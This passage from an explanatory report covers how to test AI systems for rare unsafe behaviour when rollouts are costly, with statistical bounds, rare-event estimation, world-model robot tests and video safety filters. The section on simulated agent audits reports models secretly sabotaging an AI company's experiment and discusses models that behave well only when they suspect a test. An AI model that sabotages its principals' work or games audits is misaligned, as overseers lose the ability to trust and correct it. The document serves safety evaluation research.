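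When rollouts are expensive, fresh labels may add relatively little to the total cost, because on-policy training has already produced the outputs. For 15-second videos, comparing 2,000 pairs would take one person about 17 hours, or $500 at $30 an hour. Using five raters and refreshing the judge three times would bring this to $7,500, compared with about $86,000 to rent the GPUs for the MiniMax-H3 run. The 2,000 pairs are Gao and colleagues' minimum for text, and a good video judge could need many times more. In robotics, people already record whether each real trial succeeded, so real trials come with labels, but imagined trials and surrogate predictions don't.

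An anchor gives little protection against a new but rare fault. Suppose the policy starts to produce a harmful kind of clip that never appears in the trusted data, but does so only 1% of the time and otherwise matches the data. The forward KL is only about 0.01. The reverse KL is about 0.08 if the reference model gives such clips a probability of one in a million. A modest gain in reward could outweigh either penalty.

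## Testing for rare unsafe behaviour

If 1% of a model's clips are harmful, a tester who watches 300 has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Finding a fault that appears once in 10,000 clips takes a much larger sample, and the finished model has to generate every clip in it. Expensive rollouts therefore limit safety testing as well as training.

Suppose a model fails with probability p. The chance that n independent trials contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about

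3/n.

After n trials without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Reaching that confidence for a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

A model much safer than the limit can still fail the test. If it fails once in 100,000 trials on average, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000. A test that allows one failure needs about 47,000 trials to support the same limit. Measuring the failure rate to within about 10% takes around 100 failures, or a million trials if the rate is 1 in 10,000. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) likewise notes that reliably estimating the risk of a model reproducing its training text takes orders of magnitude more samples than detecting it once.

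| Rollout | Time for one | Limit of 1 in 1,000 | Limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-second video, 50 denoising steps | 5 minutes on eight GPUs | 2,000 GPU-hours | 20,000 GPU-hours |
| 15-second video, 10 denoising steps | 1 minute on eight GPUs | 400 GPU-hours | 4,000 GPU-hours |
| Robot trial | 2 minutes (assumed) | 100 robot-hours | 1,000 robot-hours |
| Agent run | 2 hours (assumed) | 6,000 hours of running time | 60,000 hours of running time |

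Zhu and colleagues measured the video times for MiniMax-H3. With 50 denoising steps, the test would take slightly more computing than the team's whole post-training run. At $4.50 per GPU-hour, it would cost $90,000, or $18,000 with 10 steps. One person could watch all 30,000 clips in 125 hours, which would cost $3,750 at $30 an hour, so generating the clips would cost much more than judging them.

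Two minutes is a reasonable guess for a short robot trial. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which 2,500 trials took 100 hours of human work, or 2.4 minutes each.

Testing is easier to spread over many machines than training, because no trial has to wait for a model update. With 1,000 sandboxes, the agent test would take 60 hours. But developers can't simply count the rollouts from training as test trials. The MiniMax-H3 videos came from 1,500 successive versions of the model, and only the last 48 videos came from a version close to the finished one. Each new release also needs its own test.

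The limit of 3/n holds only if the test detects every failure. If it detects only a share s of them, the limit becomes 3/(s × n), so a judge who misses half of the harmful clips doubles it.

The calculation also assumes that test inputs resemble what users will send. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind missing from the test, and the model fails on 5% of them. It then fails on at least 1 in 2,000 requests overall, five times the limit, but may still pass the test every time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that data from a beta test can partly correct for this, but can't reflect later changes in requests.

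Even a correct limit on the failure rate may be too loose for a popular service. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 250,000 failures a day, and 1 in a million would mean 2,500. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes direct sampling as computationally infeasible, even for text, for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

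### Estimating rare failures from smaller samples

Researchers have developed several ways to study rare failures without waiting for them to happen by chance. Most of this work concerns text, where it is practical to check the results by repeated sampling.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most probable next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

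To avoid sampling that much, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They change the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sample answers from that, and estimate the original model's failure rate as the average of

h × p/q,

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, p is the answer's probability under the original model, and q its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is 2,000 times less probable under the original. The estimate is 100 ÷ 2,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would most likely have produced no harmful answers at all.

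The method matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It can still miss a kind of harm that the unsafe version rarely produces. It also needs the probability of each output under both versions, which nobody can compute exactly for an ordinary video diffusion model. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one request may not hold for similar ones.

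Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model. They pause a batch of partly written answers, group them by how likely they seem to end in harm, and make extra copies of the ones that seem most likely to. A partial answer that represents 1 in 1,000 of all answers might become four copies that each represent 1 in 4,000. The model then continues each copy separately, and adding up the shares represented by the harmful answers gives the estimated rate of harmful answers.

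On one story-writing prompt, the best settings needed about half as many samples as direct sampling, but a poor choice of grouping needed 2.6 times as many. Even with the best settings, estimates from individual runs were noisy, with a standard deviation of 2 in 100,000 across 40 runs, compared with a true probability of about 1.2 in 100,000.

The new method's main advantage appears when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues widened their definition of a toxic story after sampling and reused the old samples. Angell and colleagues' method then underestimated the new probability by 58%, because its unsafe version had concentrated on the old definition. Three of the four versions of the new method were within about 2% of that probability.

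Copying partial rollouts might help when rollouts are slow or expensive, because the shared beginning only has to be run once. An agent developer could copy a sandbox halfway through a job. A video developer could copy a half-denoised clip, but would have to add noise afterwards, or every copy would finish the same way. A robotics developer could not copy a physical table and cloth in the middle of a trial. Liu and colleagues tested only text, so the savings elsewhere are unknown.

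Jones and colleagues use a small set of requests to forecast the worst result in a larger one. They estimate the probability that each request produces a particular harmful output, then extrapolate from the ten highest values. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4, and their method assumes it will do so again with each further tenfold increase in requests. The riskiest of 100,000 requests would then have a probability of about 1 in 60.

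Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. That is accurate enough to warn a developer, but not to certify that a model is safe. Across all settings, 34% of forecasts were too low. Most of the experiments also relied on a language model's ability to compute the probability of a given answer in one pass without generating it, a shortcut that isn't available for video.

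*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model shows rare behaviour using only prompts and responses, so outsiders can apply the method to a commercial model. Eshra and colleagues test a set of prompts, keep the tenth or so with the worst responses, create variations that do at least as badly, and repeat. If one in ten prompts passes at each of four successive thresholds, the final event has a probability of 1 in 10,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often a model writes far too much. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution built with another language model, and they warn against reading the results as rates in deployment.

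### Testing robots in imagined scenes

In testing, as in training, a robot developer can replace physical trials with a world model. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings to predict what the robot's four cameras would see after a sequence of movements. They then compared its predictions for eight versions of a robot policy with the results of more than 1,600 real trials.

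The simulator ranked the policies accurately on familiar tasks but underestimated their success rates. The team used an image editor to add coloured cloths, soft toys and unfamiliar objects to the scenes, then recreated those scenes with real props. For the best policy, predicted and real success had a correlation of 0.86 across the four kinds of change, which is weak evidence with so few points. The simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would lower success the most. In many of the simulated failures, the robot reached for a familiar object instead, such as a banana when told to pick up a pink brush.

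The safety tests used scenes that would be dangerous to set up. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close the lid. The real robot did the same when the team staged both scenes with props. These examples show that a world model can find real hazards, but the team doesn't report how many it missed. Each simulated episode lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

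Other teams report similar or closer agreement with real success rates. The correlation was 0.88 in *PlayWorld* (2026), 0.95 for three policies in *ProWorld* (2026), and 0.98 for six policies in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026). In the last study, the world model received each policy's actions in advance, so the test didn't measure how a policy would react to the imagined images.

A high correlation is useful for choosing between policies, but it doesn't make the predicted rates correct. A simulator that predicted half the real success rate for every policy would have a perfect correlation. The direction of the error also varies. Veo's predicted success rates were too low, while both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks look easier than they were. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes training that cut the average error in predicted success from 12.9 to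 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator. The remaining error is about 700 times as large as a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

Faster simulation can make the predictions worse. According to *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some world models reversed the real ranking of two policies when they used only two sampling steps. Ma and colleagues analysed 324,000 simulated segments and found that following the robot's actions faithfully over a long episode mattered more for accurate predictions than short-term visual realism. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), agreement with real results also depends on which policies a team tests, because a new policy may exploit the simulator's errors, as can happen in training.

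A developer could run 30,000 simulated trials without using a robot, but the resulting limit would apply to the simulator, which may never produce an accident that is missing from its training data. Developers can estimate how much a simulator misses by staging hazards with props, as Google DeepMind did.

### Simulated audits for agents

For agents, the simulator can be another language model. Lynch and colleagues used Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, as the automated auditor in their workplace tests. The simulator can immediately make up a result for a command that would take an hour on a real computer, so an audit can cover a long job without the wait.

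The auditor's freedom to invent situations helps it find failures, but makes it harder to estimate how common they are. In the scenario about an AI company's experiment, ten of the twelve models never secretly sabotaged the work in 20 runs each. Each of those models could still do so up to about 14% of the time. Pooling their 200 runs gives a limit of 1.5%, but this applies only to the average of the ten models in that scenario.

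More runs won't help if the model recognises the test. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it suspects an audit, and it suspects one in 90% of test runs. Only the other 10% show how it would behave in real use, so 30,000 clean runs support a limit of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. In practice nobody knows this share, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro said that the scenario might be a test, more often than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. Voicing suspicion therefore didn't clearly make it behave better or worse, though 20 runs are too few to settle this. Suspicion can make a test overstate unsafe behaviour as well as understate it, since a model might also misbehave because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

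### Filters and steering for video

A video developer can try to make the generator safer or use separate filters to block harmful requests and clips. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) includes safety among the goals of post-training but lists safety-aware generation as an open challenge. SafeSora, a 2024 data set of human preferences about generated videos, was an early attempt to supply training data for safer generation. Researchers now also use its prompts for testing.

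Developers can also act before post-training. Google DeepMind removed unsafe content from Veo's pretraining data, according to Choromanski and colleagues. After training, a prompt filter can reject a request before the model uses any compute to generate a clip, and an output filter can check the finished clip.

Kundu, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling The REINS*, propose changing the model's internal activations during generation while leaving its weights unchanged. A classifier labels the model's own clips as safe or unsafe, and a statistical method finds the direction in which the activations of the two groups differ most. During roughly the first half of denoising, REINS moves the activations of one middle layer towards the safe side.

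Across nine open models, steering raised the average share of clips that a classifier labelled safe from 51% to 74% on SafeSora prompts, and from 25% to 46% on a harder set, SafeWatch-Bench. The best model reached 99% on SafeSora, while another rose only from 3% to 18% on SafeWatch-Bench. An automatic judge rated the steered clips higher on visual quality in 39% of SafeSora comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference, so steering often made clips look worse.

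These prompts are meant to provoke unsafe clips, so the rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary use produces them. With steering, about a quarter of the SafeSora clips were still unsafe, so steering is far from making failures rare.

Kundu and colleagues also compared REINS with a prompt filter on a small version of Wan2.1.

| Defence | Safe clips, standard prompts | Safe clips, prompts designed to evade filters |
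|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 42% |
| Prompt filter | 67% | 61% |
| REINS | 72% | 79% |

The filter raised the share of safe outputs by 15 points on standard prompts and by 19 points on the attacks. These figures don't support the paper's description of the filter's performance as collapsing under attack. REINS did better in both cases, though the comparison covers only one filter on one small model.

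Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its filters. They can also avoid REINS by running the original weights without it. A company that keeps its model on its own servers doesn't have this problem with either defence.

### Why developers use filters

Kundu and colleagues give cost as a reason to avoid safety fine-tuning, which needs large labelled data sets and a lot of computing, and may lower the quality of ordinary videos. But they are arguing for their own method, so this isn't evidence of why companies chose filters. They also object that output filters waste the computing spent on blocked clips. That waste is small if the filter blocks few clips, since blocking 1% of them wastes 1% of the computing used for generation.

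Filters can also reduce the number of clips needed for testing. Suppose a generator produces 300 clips with no harmful ones, and a filter then blocks all of 300 harmful clips from another source. The generator's rate of harmful clips and the filter's miss rate are then both likely to be below 1%, so fewer than 1 clip in 10,000 would be harmful and reach a user. This takes 600 clips instead of 30,000, although confidence may fall from 95% to as low as 90%. The harmful clips must resemble those the generator would make, because a filter that recognises recorded violence may miss a strange-looking generated version. Attackers will also look for requests that get past both defences.

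A filter is also quicker to update than the generator, an advantage that has little to do with expensive rollouts. Liu and colleagues note that definitions of harm keep changing as people identify new risks. If a company bans a new kind of clip, it can update the filter and test it on stored clips the same day. Changing the generator would require more training and then new tests of quality and safety.

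Developers also use filters where rollouts are cheap. Kundu and colleagues cite Meta's Llama Guard as an example of prompt filtering. It checks conversations with chatbots, whose answers cost a few cents or less. The expense of video may strengthen the case for filters, but it can't be the only reason developers use them.
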